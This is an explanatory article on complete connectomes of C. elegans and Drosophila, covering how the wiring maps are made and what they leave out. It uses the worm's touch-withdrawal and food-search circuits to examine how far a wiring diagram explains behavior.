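# Complete connectomes and how far a wiring diagram explains behavior

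## What a complete wiring diagram records

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a whole brain, and of the synapses through which they signal to one another. Biologists have completed such maps for very few animals. The first, in 1986, was of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a map of the larva's brain came out in 2023 and one of the adult brain in 2024. In 2026 two groups published maps that cover the adult fly's brain together with its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) lists only sea squirts and comb jellies, apart from worms, as having had complete connectomes before its own fly map.

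The worm map grew out of a plan that Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, made in the 1960s. He wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how it produces behavior, and he chose the worm partly because it was small enough for someone to trace every cell. Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, a history of the project, recounts that Brenner thought a structural description was essential but insufficient. The record so far supports both views. The map became the standard reference for worm research, but Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, reports that the circuits behind the worm's behavior are still incompletely described and the functions of many of its neurons unknown.

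### Neurons and how they affect one another

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells or the outside world and passes signals on. Its body sends out long, thin branches called neurites, and most of its contacts with other neurons are on these branches. Sensory neurons respond to things such as touch or odor, motor neurons act on muscles, and interneurons make up the rest.

Most contacts between neurons are chemical synapses. When the sending cell becomes active, small sacs inside it release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a gap 10 to 20 nanometers wide, and the chemical acts on receptors in the membrane of the receiving cell. The signal travels one way. A connection is excitatory if it makes the receiving cell more active and inhibitory if it makes the cell less active, and neuroscientists call this property the connection's sign. Its gain is how much one synapse,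 or one unit of input, changes the receiving cell. Sign and gain depend on the receptors and the electrical properties of the receiving cell as well as on the transmitter, so two connections can look alike under a microscope but act very differently.

A gap junction is a direct electrical link between neighboring cells. Current flows through channels that cross both membranes, without a chemical transmitter. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, treat every gap junction in the worm as two-way, because nobody had shown one-way conduction there and electron micrographs could not reveal it.

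A wiring diagram does not record the routes of neuromodulators, which are chemicals, often short protein fragments called neuropeptides, that change how neurons respond. They can drift through the body and act on cells that have no synapse with their source. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) therefore mapped the worm's neuropeptide signals separately in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

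### From a slice of tissue to a table of numbers

The thinnest neurites in the worm are about 50 nanometers across, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, as *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* explains. Mapping a full connectome therefore requires cutting the animal into thousands of extremely thin sections, photographing each one in an electron microscope, and following every neurite from picture to picture.

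Brenner's group did this by hand. Nichol Thomson cut the sections. John White spent years building a computer system for the tracing, but the machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough for the job. Instead, he and the technician Eileen Southgate printed the micrographs on large sheets and followed each neuron from sheet to sheet by marking it with its own colored number. When two trails met at a branch point, they replaced one set of numbers with the other. The work took 15 years from White's start in 1969.

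The fly maps were made in the same sequence, except that software did the first tracing. Bates and colleagues cut a female fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 sections, collected them on tape, and imaged them at 4 by 4 nanometers per pixel, with 45 nanometers from one section to the next. Neural networks then divided the stack of images into separate cells. Such software makes mistakes, typically by fusing two cells or breaking one into pieces, and people have to find and correct them. This step, called proofreading, takes most of the labor. For this map, 155 proofreaders put in about 38.6 person-years over three and a half years. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) estimate 33 person-years for the adult brain map known as FlyWire. They proofread 826 neurons again and found that the existing tracings agreed with the new ones at an average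 score of 99.2% by volume.

Finding the synapses is a separate step with a higher error rate. In the map by Bates and colleagues, 87% of the synapses that the software marked were real, and the software found 78% of the real ones.

The result is a table, *W*. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ, in row *i* and column *j*, is the number of synapses from cell *j* onto cell *i*, so each row lists one cell's inputs and each column lists one cell's outputs. (Varshney and colleagues use the opposite convention, from *i* to *j*.) Nearly all the entries are zero. The table for the FlyWire brain has about 19 billion entries, and Dorkenwald and colleagues find 2.7 million connections of five synapses or more. They use five as the cutoff because a single synapse may well be a software error, but several independent errors between the same two cells are improbable. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, and the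 largest has more than 2,400. Gap junctions, if the map includes them, go into a second table, which is symmetric.

How much of a working network is in *W*? In about the simplest model anyone uses, a cell adds up what its partners send it:

input to cell *i* = sum over all cells *j* of (gain × sign × *W*ᵢⱼ × activity of cell *j*)

The connectome supplies *W*ᵢⱼ. It does not record activity, which changes from moment to moment and is absent from a dead, sliced brain. The worm's micrographs do not show the sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) reports that the electrical recordings needed to determine it are still lacking. The paper follows the usual convention that 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA inhibit their targets. For the fly, software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the look of its synapses,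 and Dorkenwald and colleagues then assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. They also assume one transmitter per neuron, though they know of exceptions.

The gain has no such proxy, and modelers commonly give every synapse the same one, so the modeled strength of a connection depends only on its synapse count. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect many synapses to mean a strong effect "other things being equal", which is reasonable but uncertain. Some worm data also include the size of each synapse, but *Synchronization properties* and most other analyses use counts. The reason, according to *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect*, is that it is unclear what a synapse's size means for the signal.

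Even the synapse count depends on a convention. In worms and flies, one release site often faces several receiving cells. FlyWire counts each pairing as a separate synapse. Varshney and colleagues also count every partner in the worm, although they could not tell from the images which of the adjacent cells receives the signal.

### The maps and their gaps

Brenner liked the idea that a complete map would refute anyone who proposed a hidden connection: "There are no other wires, we know all the wires!" That was somewhat premature in 1986. The paper by White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner reported about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions (synapses from motor neurons onto muscle). The tracing itself was very accurate. According to Emmons, when researchers later made the worm's neurons fluoresce and compared their shapes with the drawings, they found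 one error.

The *C. elegans* map lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons in the ventral cord and did not document the dorsal side of the midbody. Some later users filled the gap by assuming that the recorded motor neurons were typical of the others. The map also combined sections from several worms, because no single series covered a whole one. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons* lists five animals: three adult hermaphrodites (the worm's self-fertile sex), one larva and one male.

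Varshney and colleagues returned to the original sections and notebooks and added or updated more than 3,000 contacts in a revision published in a journal in 2011. They also checked that the records agreed with each other, so that if the entry for cell A listed a synapse onto cell B, the entry for B listed one from A. They re-examined the micrographs to resolve 561 synapses that failed this check or the matching one for gap junctions. They estimated that the revised diagram was about 90% complete, with about 5% of chemical synapses missing and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in conventionally prepared tissue.

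Cook and colleagues published a further revision in 2019, covering both sexes. *A weighted network analysis framework* compares it with the older one, leaving out the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has its own small nervous system. The number of connected pairs of neurons in the hermaphrodite rises from 2,194 to 3,565. Both tables describe the same kind of adult worm, so this increase of more than 60% probably comes more from how people read the images than from differences between the animals.

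In 2021 Witvliet and colleagues added maps of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites at ages from hatching to adulthood. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*, which uses these data, notes that they cover only the nerve ring and the ventral ganglion, roughly the worm's brain, and record gap junctions only partially. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* lists eight hermaphrodite maps with 225 neurons each, in which connections increase from 775 at hatching to 2,193 and 2,189 in two adults.

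In the fly maps, "complete" means that proofreaders have accounted for practically every neuron, but many synapses remain unassigned. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, linked 75% of the synaptic sites in the larva's brain to a neuron. In FlyWire, software detected around 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million join two traced neurons. Bates and colleagues identified the cells on both sides of 18% of the synapses in their map. The unassigned synapses are mostly on fine twigs that nobody has yet reattached to their neurons.

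Winding and colleagues argue that losing twigs does little harm because a neuron usually contacts the same partner on several branches, so the losses lower the counts of known connections but seldom hide a strong one. This is plausible for identifying which neurons connect, but less reassuring about the counts themselves, since Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the share of attached synapses differs between brain regions.

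FlyWire also leaves out gap junctions, because its images are too coarse to identify them, and it stops at the neck. Rachel Wilson, one of the senior researchers on the brain-and-cord map BANC, described the earlier maps as "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. BANC identifies motor neurons for the legs, wings, neck and several other parts, along with sense organs and hormone-releasing cells. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes a male map that also covers brain and cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that the male map has 125 million synaptic connections and calls it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. Both 2026 maps lack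 the lamina, the first processing layer behind the eye, so anyone tracing vision from the photoreceptors inward still needs FlyWire.

| Map | What it covers | Neurons | Connections | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, 1986 | Adult worm, hermaphrodite | 302 | About 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions | Details for 58 motor neurons; dorsal midbody; sign |
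| Varshney and colleagues, 2011 | The same, without the pharynx | 279 with synapses | 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions, 1,410 neuromuscular junctions | About 10% of the wiring; sign |
| Cook and colleagues, 2019 | Adult worms of both sexes | 280 (hermaphrodite) and 358 (male), without the pharynx | 3,565 and 3,905 chemically connected pairs | Effect of synapse size unclear |
| Witvliet and colleagues, 2021 | Eight worms from hatching to adulthood, nerve ring and ventral ganglion | 225 | 775 connected pairs at hatching, about 2,190 in adults | Rest of the body; many gap junctions |
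| Winding and colleagues, 2023 | Fly larva, brain | 3,016 | About 548,000 synaptic sites | A quarter of the sites have no known neuron |
| FlyWire (Dorkenwald and colleagues), 2024 | Adult female fly, brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million synapses | Gap junctions; nerve cord |
| BANC (Bates and colleagues), June 2026 | Adult female fly, brain and cord | 155,916, some only roughly proofread | Both partners known for 18% of detected synapses | Lamina; most receiving twigs |
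| MaleCNS (Berg and colleagues), September 2026 | Adult male fly, brain and cord | About 166,700 | 125 million synaptic connections | Lamina |

The worm rows mix counts of synapses with counts of connected pairs, as their sources do, and one pair may share many synapses. FlyWire's totals also depend on the release. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* uses an earlier release with 127,978 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from it are photoreceptors that proofreaders had not yet finished.

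### How far two animals agree

White and Southgate could assemble a mosaic only because worms are so alike that the same cell can be recognized in each. Varshney and colleagues put the reproducibility of worm connections at more than 75%, which is high, but a sizable minority of contacts could still differ from one worm to the next.

Winding and colleagues had only one larva, but they could compare the left and right halves of its brain because 93% of the neurons there have a mirror twin. Most weak connections, those with one or two synapses, had no match on the other side, but over 80% of connections with five or more synapses had one, as did over 95% of those with ten or more. The weak connections make up about two-thirds of the total but hold only 28% of the synapses. Winding and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatches come from chance in development or from errors in the map.

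In the 2023 preprint of *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, Schlegel and colleagues compared FlyWire with the "hemibrain", an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections were largely stable, though the most common cell type in the mushroom body, a center for learning, is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain. Connection weights were "surprisingly variable" both between the two animals and within one. Their rule of thumb is to trust a connection that has more than ten synapses or supplies more than 1% of the target's input.

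Male and female flies also differ, though they share most of their neurons. Berg and colleagues find that the differences are concentrated in the higher brain centers and that the sensory and motor periphery is largely the same.

The pattern of strong connections looks like a property of the species, so one animal's map is a fair guide to it. The exact synapse counts depend partly on the individual and include an unknown amount of mapping error. This matters for any model that infers connection strength from synapse counts, because two healthy flies that behave alike would have different counts.

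### What "explaining behavior" can mean

People often mean different things when they ask whether the connectome explains a behavior. The most modest is that one can trace a path by following synapses from a sensory neuron to a muscle. This worked well for the worm's response to a light touch. But in the nerve ring, which controls most of the worm's behavior, Emmons points out that the neurons connect so densely that one can get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps. A path from nose to muscle therefore exists for practically any behavior, and finding one is weak evidence that the animal uses it.

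Prediction requires more, because the map must show what will happen after an ablation, the killing of a chosen neuron, usually with a laser, or after a particular cell is stimulated. The map then has to be right about which paths matter, and an experiment can prove it wrong. Varshney and colleagues described their own analysis as mainly "hypothesis-generating", which fairly describes most of what wiring diagrams offer so far. Bates and colleagues compute an "influence" score between pairs of neurons, assuming that signals spread through the network linearly. These scores are also hypotheses that recordings would have to confirm.

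Simulation means running the whole network on a computer and comparing the output with a real animal. The modeler has to assume every sign and gain or fit them to data, so it is unclear whether a good match is due to the wiring or to the fitting.

Finally, an account can be short enough for a person to remember and reason with. For example, "touch on the head drives the backward circuit, touch on the tail the forward one" lets a reader work out new cases without a computer. Such an account doesn't require a simulation, and people could build a simulated worm that crawled perfectly without understanding its behavior any better than the living worm's.

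In an artificial neural network, the counterpart of the wiring table is the set of weights, the numbers that fix the sign and strength of every connection. Anyone who has the weights file can read, copy and change all of them. Does that complete access amount to understanding the network, and if so, in which of these senses? Or is it a starting point like the one worm biologists have had since 1986?

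## How the worm backs away from a touch

A worm backs away if an experimenter strokes it near the head with an eyebrow hair, and crawls forward if the stroke lands near the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) worked out the circuit behind both responses in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a year before the full worm map came out. Their co-authors included the four people who published that map. The circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. It is probably the clearest case of wiring data leading researchers to the right cells, though they needed other experiments to find out what those cells do.

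### The route from skin to muscle

Worm neurons have short letter codes for names. Three touch receptors, the left and right ALM and the single AVM, cover the front of the body, and three more, the two PLM cells and PVM, cover the rear. When something presses on the skin, channels in the receptor's membrane open and current flows in.

The receptors contact a small group of interneurons that biologists call command interneurons, because they connect to motor neurons along most of the body. AVA and AVD act on the motor neurons for backward crawling, and AVB and PVC act on those for forward crawling. (The same cells also take part in ordinary crawling.)

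When something touches the head, current passes from the front receptors through gap junctions into AVD. AVD excites AVA, AVA activates the backward motor neurons, and the worm reverses. When something touches the tail, current passes from PLM through gap junctions into PVC, which acts with AVB on the forward motor neurons.

The receptors also make chemical synapses, mostly onto the opposite side of the circuit, with the front receptors connecting to the forward cells and PLM to the backward cells. The micrographs show this crossed pattern but not whether the synapses excite or inhibit. Chalfie and colleagues proposed that the gap junctions excite and the chemical synapses inhibit, so that a touch starts one movement and suppresses the other. Excitation through the gap junctions was a fairly safe guess, since current flows through them from the more active cell into the less active one. They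 inferred the inhibition from the worm's behavior, since a tail touch that strongly excited the backward cell AVA would make the worm back into whatever had touched it.

### Killing cells to test the diagram

Chalfie and colleagues tested these roles by laser ablation. Because the worm is transparent, an experimenter can focus a laser on a single cell in a living larva under a microscope and kill it. The animal grows up without that cell, and the experimenter compares its behavior with that of an intact worm. Chalfie and colleagues killed the precursor cells that would have divided to produce the neurons.

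| Cells killed | Position in the wiring | Effect on the worm |
|---|---|---|
| ALM and AVM | Front receptors, with gap junctions to the backward cells | No longer backs away from a head touch |
| PLM | Tail receptors, with gap junctions to PVC | No longer moves forward from a tail touch |
| PVM | Receptor in the rear half of the body | Both responses remain |
| AVD | Between the front receptors and AVA | Disrupts the head response in young worms; older worms have a second route |
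| PVC | Between the tail receptors and the forward motor neurons | Loses the tail response |
| AVA | Main input to the backward motor neurons | Cannot back up properly |
| AVB | Main input to the forward motor neurons | Cannot crawl forward properly |

The wiring gave Chalfie and colleagues a list of candidate cells and the order in which signals would reach them. Ablation showed which of these cells the worm needs. Some were unnecessary. PVM looks like the other touch receptors, and the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that it responds to gentle touch on the rear of the body, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an escape. The touch receptors also synapse onto many cells that probably have nothing to do with movement.

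Ablation also showed that the circuit changes with age. AVM forms only after hatching, and as the worm matures the head response gains a second pathway, through AVB. AVB drives forward movement, so this pathway presumably works by shutting that drive off. Larvae depend more heavily on AVD than adults do, which a map of an adult doesn't show.

Chalfie and Sulston had earlier collected mutant worms that moved well but ignored a light touch. By studying the damaged genes, biologists found the channel proteins that turn pressure into current, a step they could not have discovered from the wiring or the ablations.

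Ablation has its own weaknesses. A precursor may give rise to several cells, so killing it can remove more than the intended neuron, and the rest of the nervous system may adjust as the worm grows. Karbowski (2019), in *Deciphering neural circuits for C. elegans behavior by computations and perturbations*, adds that removing one neuron can change the circuit's input from neighboring networks by an amount that is hard to estimate. The effect should be worst for cells with many connections, such as the command interneurons.

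Researchers later got around some of these problems by giving chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins, which let them switch the cells on or off in an otherwise intact worm. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* reports that activating AVM and ALM with light makes the worm reverse just as a touch would, and that silencing the command interneurons weakens that reversal. This supports the order of steps that Chalfie and colleagues inferred. However, the silencing protein was also present in several other types of neuron, so the experiment doesn't quite isolate the role of the command interneurons.

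### Working out the signs from damaged worms

A tap on the side of the dish shakes the whole worm, so it stimulates the front and rear receptors together. Wicks and Rankin (1995), in *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, killed the cells of the touch circuit one type at a time and observed how the worms responded to taps. Their results mostly confirmed the roles that Chalfie and colleagues had assigned to these cells. But they found no role for LUA, the fifth pair of interneurons, which Chalfie and colleagues had included because it appeared to link the tail receptors to the command cells. They also found that two types of cell outside the touch circuit, PVD and DVA, affect the response.

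In his doctoral thesis, *A circuit analysis of habituation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Wicks explains the tap response as two competing reflexes. The front receptors drive the worm backward, the rear receptors drive it forward, and the outcome depends on how strongly the tap recruits each. The backward reflex dominates in intact worms, 98% of which reversed when tapped.

In *A dynamic network simulation of the nematode tap withdrawal circuit*, Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin (1996) used this competition to estimate whether neurons in the circuit were excitatory or inhibitory, which nobody had measured. They simulated the circuit with different combinations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and looked for the one that best reproduced the behavior of worms with particular cells missing.

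Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans*, set out the model's equations. It has nine cell types: the receptors ALM, AVM, PLM and PVD, and the interneurons AVA, AVB, AVD, PVC and DVA. Each has a voltage *V*, which drifts back to a resting value when the cell has no input. Cell *j* changes the voltage of cell *i* through two kinds of current:

gap-junction current = *n*(gap) × *g*(gap) × (*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)

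synaptic current = *n*(syn) × *g*(syn) × *s*(*V*ⱼ) × (*E*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)

The two *n* values are the numbers of contacts, taken from the wiring diagram. The *g* values are conductances that set the strength of each contact, with one value for all gap junctions and another for all chemical synapses. The term *s* varies smoothly between 0 and 1 with the voltage of the sending cell, and is 0.5 when that cell is at rest. *E*ⱼ is the voltage toward which a chemical synapse pulls the receiving cell. It determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits, and is high for an excitatory neuron and low for an inhibitory one. Gap junctions have no such term because they only pull the voltages of two cells together.

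To turn voltages into behavior, the model adds up the difference between AVA and AVB over time after the tap:

tendency to reverse ∝ ∫ (*V*(AVA) − *V*(AVB)) d*t*

The worm reverses if the total is large and positive, speeds up if it is large and negative, and does not respond if it is near zero. Each of the nine cell types can have either sign, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

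The predicted signs make the two halves of the circuit oppose each other. *SIM-CE* (2017), a paper on a simulation platform, rebuilt the circuit with the 1986 wiring and signs from Wicks and Rankin's work. Stimulating AVM in that model activated AVA and suppressed AVB, as it should for a touch near the head. This result only confirms that the model runs as intended, because the signs came from fitting the worm's behavior. Islam and colleagues describe the signs as "experimentally determined", which is too strong, because Wicks's thesis presents them as predictions from a simulation.

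The same wiring diagram with the same signs can also produce different behaviors, depending on the strength of a few connections. Islam and colleagues kept the wiring and signs fixed and varied the gap-junction conductances of three types of sensory neuron. For the intact circuit and for four ablations, they found some ranges that guarantee a reversal, others that guarantee acceleration and others that guarantee no response. The relative sizes of these ranges matched the trends in real worms with one exception, which Wicks had also encountered. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) uses the tap circuit as a controller for standard tasks in reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

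Later recordings fit the general picture of opposing signals from the head and tail, but they support the touch circuit only indirectly because they involve chemical sensors. When worms avoid harmful chemicals, sensory neurons in the head excite AVA and those in the tail inhibit it. Both groups use the transmitter glutamate, so knowing the transmitter would not have been enough to tell which of these connections excite AVA and which inhibit it.

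The assumption that each neuron has one sign, excitatory or inhibitory, has held up less well. Karbowski notes that a worm neuron can excite one partner and inhibit another. A model that gives each neuron one sign can at best recover some kind of average.

*Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion* also infers signs from ablations, using the time worms spend crawling forward after losing particular neurons. Worms without PVC spent more time going forward, although Chalfie and colleagues had identified PVC as a cell that promotes forward movement. The paper concludes that PVC is probably inhibitory overall, as is ASH, a sensory neuron for harmful stimuli. Yet imaging of live neurons suggested that ASH excites AVA. The paper argues that the findings are compatible because its method estimates only a neuron's average sign. That may be right, but an average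 sign is little help in predicting what happens at a particular synapse.

According to Karbowski, a later version of this approach predicted that all the connections among the command interneurons are inhibitory. In partial support, he cites evidence that AVA acts on one type of motor neuron through a receptor that lets in chloride, which normally inhibits a cell. He still calls the result a "strong prediction" that needs direct recordings.

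Perhaps the best evidence on how much the touch receptors' chemical synapses matter comes from a mutant. The receptors release glutamate, and the gene *eat-4* affects how much glutamate a neuron has available to release. According to the encyclopedia entry *C. Elegans*, worms with a defective *eat-4* gene respond normally to a single tap, which suggests that gap junctions carry most of the first response. If so, the response to a first tap is little evidence of which of the receptors' chemical synapses excite and which inhibit, and a simulation could get some of them wrong and still reproduce the behavior.

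### Why this circuit was a favorable case

A signal from a touch receptor can reach a motor neuron through only one or two interneurons, so there are few plausible routes to compare. Apart from the motor neurons, the circuit has just 16 cells, and an experimenter can recognize each one in every worm. The front and rear receptors cover largely separate parts of the body, so a touch in one place sends input mainly to one half of the circuit.

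The most important connections happen to be gap junctions, so Chalfie and colleagues did not need to know whether each one was excitatory or inhibitory. They would have found it much harder to make predictions from the wiring diagram if the circuit had relied on chemical synapses.

The behavior is also easy to score, because the worm reliably goes either backward or forward. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* treats the command neurons as groups that switch on and off at random and examines how escape could become almost certain. In the model, inhibiting the forward cells makes it so, whether or not the backward cells are excited. Exciting the backward cells alone does not, because the forward cells still switch on from time to time. It is unclear where this inhibition would come from after a tap, since the *eat-4* mutants respond normally.

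Single cells matter unusually much in the touch response. Karbowski points out that removing random neurons rarely changes how a worm moves. If the response had been spread over dozens of interchangeable cells, killing them one type at a time would have shown very little.

### What the diagram left out

Worms respond less to repeated taps, a simple form of learning called habituation. In *Short-term memory for tap-habituation in the roundworm C. elegans*, Bernardos found that 30 taps made reversals less likely and shorter. According to the encyclopedia entry, the memory lasts less than 15 minutes after closely spaced taps but one to two hours after widely spaced ones. The wiring diagram gives no reason to expect these durations.

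Wicks found that the forward and backward reflexes each habituate without the other, and that habituation in the intact worm is the sum of the two. At least two processes depend on the interval between taps, one affecting how fast the response fades and the other how fast it recovers. To find where the change occurs, he checked whether tap training also weakened withdrawal from stimuli other than touch. If the change were in AVA, for example, other reversals that rely on AVA should weaken too. The wiring showed which cells the responses share, but he had to test trained worms to tell the possibilities apart.

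*eat-4* mutants habituate faster than normal worms, even though their first response is normal. Glutamate release therefore seems to matter more for sustaining the response than for starting it. Habituation of the escape that ASH triggers also depends on neuropeptides, which act on both neurons and muscles.

The response also depends on what the worm is doing. During a turn, inhibitory feedback from neurons active in turning suppresses the reversal. The circuit covers only gentle touch. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits* lists at least 46 neurons that probably detect some form of touch, and sensing a harsh poke to the body requires different neurons from sensing a stroke with a hair.

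## How the worm finds food, and how one wiring diagram serves several behaviors

Worms reverse almost every time someone taps their dish, but their search for food is much less predictable. An observer can measure how often a searching worm turns but cannot predict when it will turn next. Biologists needed about twenty years after the 1986 map to find the main neurons that control the search. Many of these neurons also take part in other behaviors, and the behavior they produce often depends on chemical signals that the map does not record.

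### Runs, reversals and turns

A worm lies on its side and moves forward by passing waves of bending along its body. Each stretch of forward movement is called a run. A run ends with a reversal, in which the worm briefly backs up, or with an omega turn, in which it bends so sharply that its head almost touches its tail and its body looks like the letter Ω. The longer a reversal lasts, the more likely it is to end in an omega turn. Biologists call a bout of reversals and sharp turns a pirouette.

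The endings of the worm's odor-sensing neurons are only a few microns apart, so the worm probably does not compare the odor in two places at once. Instead, it senses whether the odor gets stronger or weaker as it moves. The worm pirouettes less often when an attractive odor gets stronger and more often when the odor gets weaker.

This is enough to bring a worm to its food. Suppose it makes one pirouette per minute while the odor gets stronger and two per minute while the odor gets weaker. If pirouettes happen at random moments, runs toward the odor last a minute on average and runs away from it last half a minute. The worm therefore drifts toward the source even if it leaves every pirouette in a random direction. Bacteria find food in much the same way, and biologists call the strategy a biased random walk.

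### Which cells taste and smell

The map showed that 11 classes of the worm's chemical-sensing neurons have endings exposed to the outside, but not what any of them detects, because that depends on proteins in the cell's membrane. In 1991 Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz reported killing these classes with a laser and testing whether the worms still moved toward various chemicals, a behavior called chemotaxis.

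One pair of neurons, ASE, mattered much more than the others. Without it, worms were far less attracted to sodium, chloride, biotin and cyclic AMP, a small molecule found in cells. Three other pairs (ADF, ASG and ASI) produced the weak attraction that remained. Four pairs contributed to the attraction to the amino acid lysine, and each could partly make up for the loss of the others.

*Odorant-selective genes and neurons mediate olfaction in C. elegans* (1993) reports that worms need different sensory neurons to detect airborne chemicals than to detect dissolved ones, so they seem to have separate senses of smell and taste. Two types of neuron detect six odors that the worm can tell apart. The worm must therefore distinguish some odors detected by the same type of neuron, and a wiring diagram cannot explain how it does so.

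Ablation worked less well deeper in the nervous system. Gray (2005) reports in the doctoral thesis *Oxygen and food modulate Caenorhabditis elegans locomotory circuits* that no single ablation abolished chemotaxis. The function may be distributed across many cells. Alternatively, chemotaxis may have several parts, such as turning more often and turning more sharply, so that an intact part hides the loss of a damaged one. Testing the second explanation required counting each kind of movement separately, rather than checking whether the worm reached its target.

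### Following the wires inward

Gray, Hill and Bargmann (2005), in *A circuit for navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used the wiring diagram to choose which cells to kill. They traced the output of the amphids, the worm's main chemical sense organs, in two ways. One was to find the shortest and strongest routes to the command interneurons and the motor neurons of the head. The other was to follow the output through four layers of synapses wherever it led, ignoring minor connections. The two methods found mostly the same cells. Half of the amphids' synaptic output went to four types of interneuron, AIA, AIB, AIY and AIZ.

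They then watched single worms on a patch of bacteria and afterward on a bare plate. On food, the worms made many short reversals. In the first minutes without food, long reversals became 10 to 20 times as frequent, omega turns increased by a similar amount, and the worms crawled about 10 times as fast, so they searched a small area thoroughly. Over the next half hour, reversals and turns became rare and the worms left in long, fairly straight runs. Gray and colleagues call these two phases local search and dispersal.

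Worms without the sensory neurons AWC or ASK turned less during local search. Worms without AIB also turned less and left early, as if they had already been off food for half an hour. Killing AIY made worms keep turning long after they would normally have left. Without AVA, the backward command neuron, worms could not make long reversals but still made omega turns at about the normal rate, so the commands for the two movements must reach the muscles by different routes.

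Some motor neurons in the head each control a single feature of a turn. After a reversal, intact worms turned by 137 degrees on average, while worms without the SMD neurons turned by 72 degrees. Intact worms favor turning toward the belly side, but worms without the RIV neurons did not.

The ablations also hinted at which synapses excite and which inhibit. AWC synapses heavily onto AIY, but AWC promotes turning and AIY suppresses it, so the simplest explanation is that AWC inhibits AIY. Worms that lacked both cells behaved like worms that lacked only AIY, as expected if AWC acts through AIY. Gray and colleagues used the same logic to suggest that many synapses in the circuit are inhibitory. This inference was reasonable but indirect, because AWC also contacts other cells that affect turning.

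Other laboratories that tested worms off food agreed about AIB and AIY but disagreed about the sensory neurons. One found that AWA and ADL also matter, and another found a role for ASE, AWA and AFD but none for AWC. Gray and colleagues suspect that the plates explain the disagreement. They moved worms between plates made of the same agar, while others used plates with a different salt content or texture, which worms can also sense. If this is right, the sensory neurons that drive the search depend on everything that changed when the worm was moved.

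### One transmitter with opposite effects

In 2007 Sreekanth Chalasani, Bargmann and colleagues tested the predicted signs with calcium imaging, using a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises in an active neuron. They also used mutants in which particular connections did not work.

AWC becomes active when an odor disappears, not when it arrives. It then releases glutamate onto AIB and AIY. The glutamate receptors on AIB excite it, while those on AIY open chloride channels and inhibit it. Since AIB promotes turning and AIY suppresses it, both effects make the worm turn more. Calcium in AIB stayed high for several minutes after the odor had gone, which fits the long period of local search.

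The ablations had therefore correctly suggested that AWC inhibits AIY. The wiring diagram showed only that AWC contacts both cells, and the convention that only GABA-releasing neurons inhibit would have wrongly predicted that AWC excites AIY. Neither the diagram nor the ablations could have shown that AWC responds to the loss of an odor.

Even knowing the transmitter and the receiving cell is not always enough to predict whether a connection excites or inhibits. The left and right ASE neurons both act on AIB through glutamate. According to *An Excitatory/Inhibitory Switch From Asymmetric Sensory Neurons Defines Postsynaptic Tuning*, the left one inhibits AIB through a chloride channel and the right one excites it through two other types of receptor. The excitatory receptors are mainly near AIB's cell body and the inhibitory ones farther away, so one would also need to know where on the cell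 each receptor sits.

Experience can also change what a connection does. Well-fed worms move toward the salt concentration in which they grew up, so the same concentration attracts some worms and repels others. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* describes how AIB responds in opposite directions to the same change in salt, depending on the worm's past. Earlier experiments had traced this to a change in how much glutamate the right ASE neuron releases at rest, while the synapse stays in the same place.

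*Neuropeptide-Driven Cross-Modal Plasticity following Sensory Loss in Caenorhabditis elegans* finds that the olfactory neuron AWC inhibits AIY more strongly in mutants that cannot feel gentle touch.

AIA shows a different problem, because one of its inputs controls how much another one counts. The sensory neuron AWA passes current into AIA through gap junctions, while AWC and ASK release glutamate that opens chloride channels on AIA. The effect of the current follows roughly from Ohm's law:

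change in AIA's voltage ≈ current from AWA × resistance of AIA's membrane

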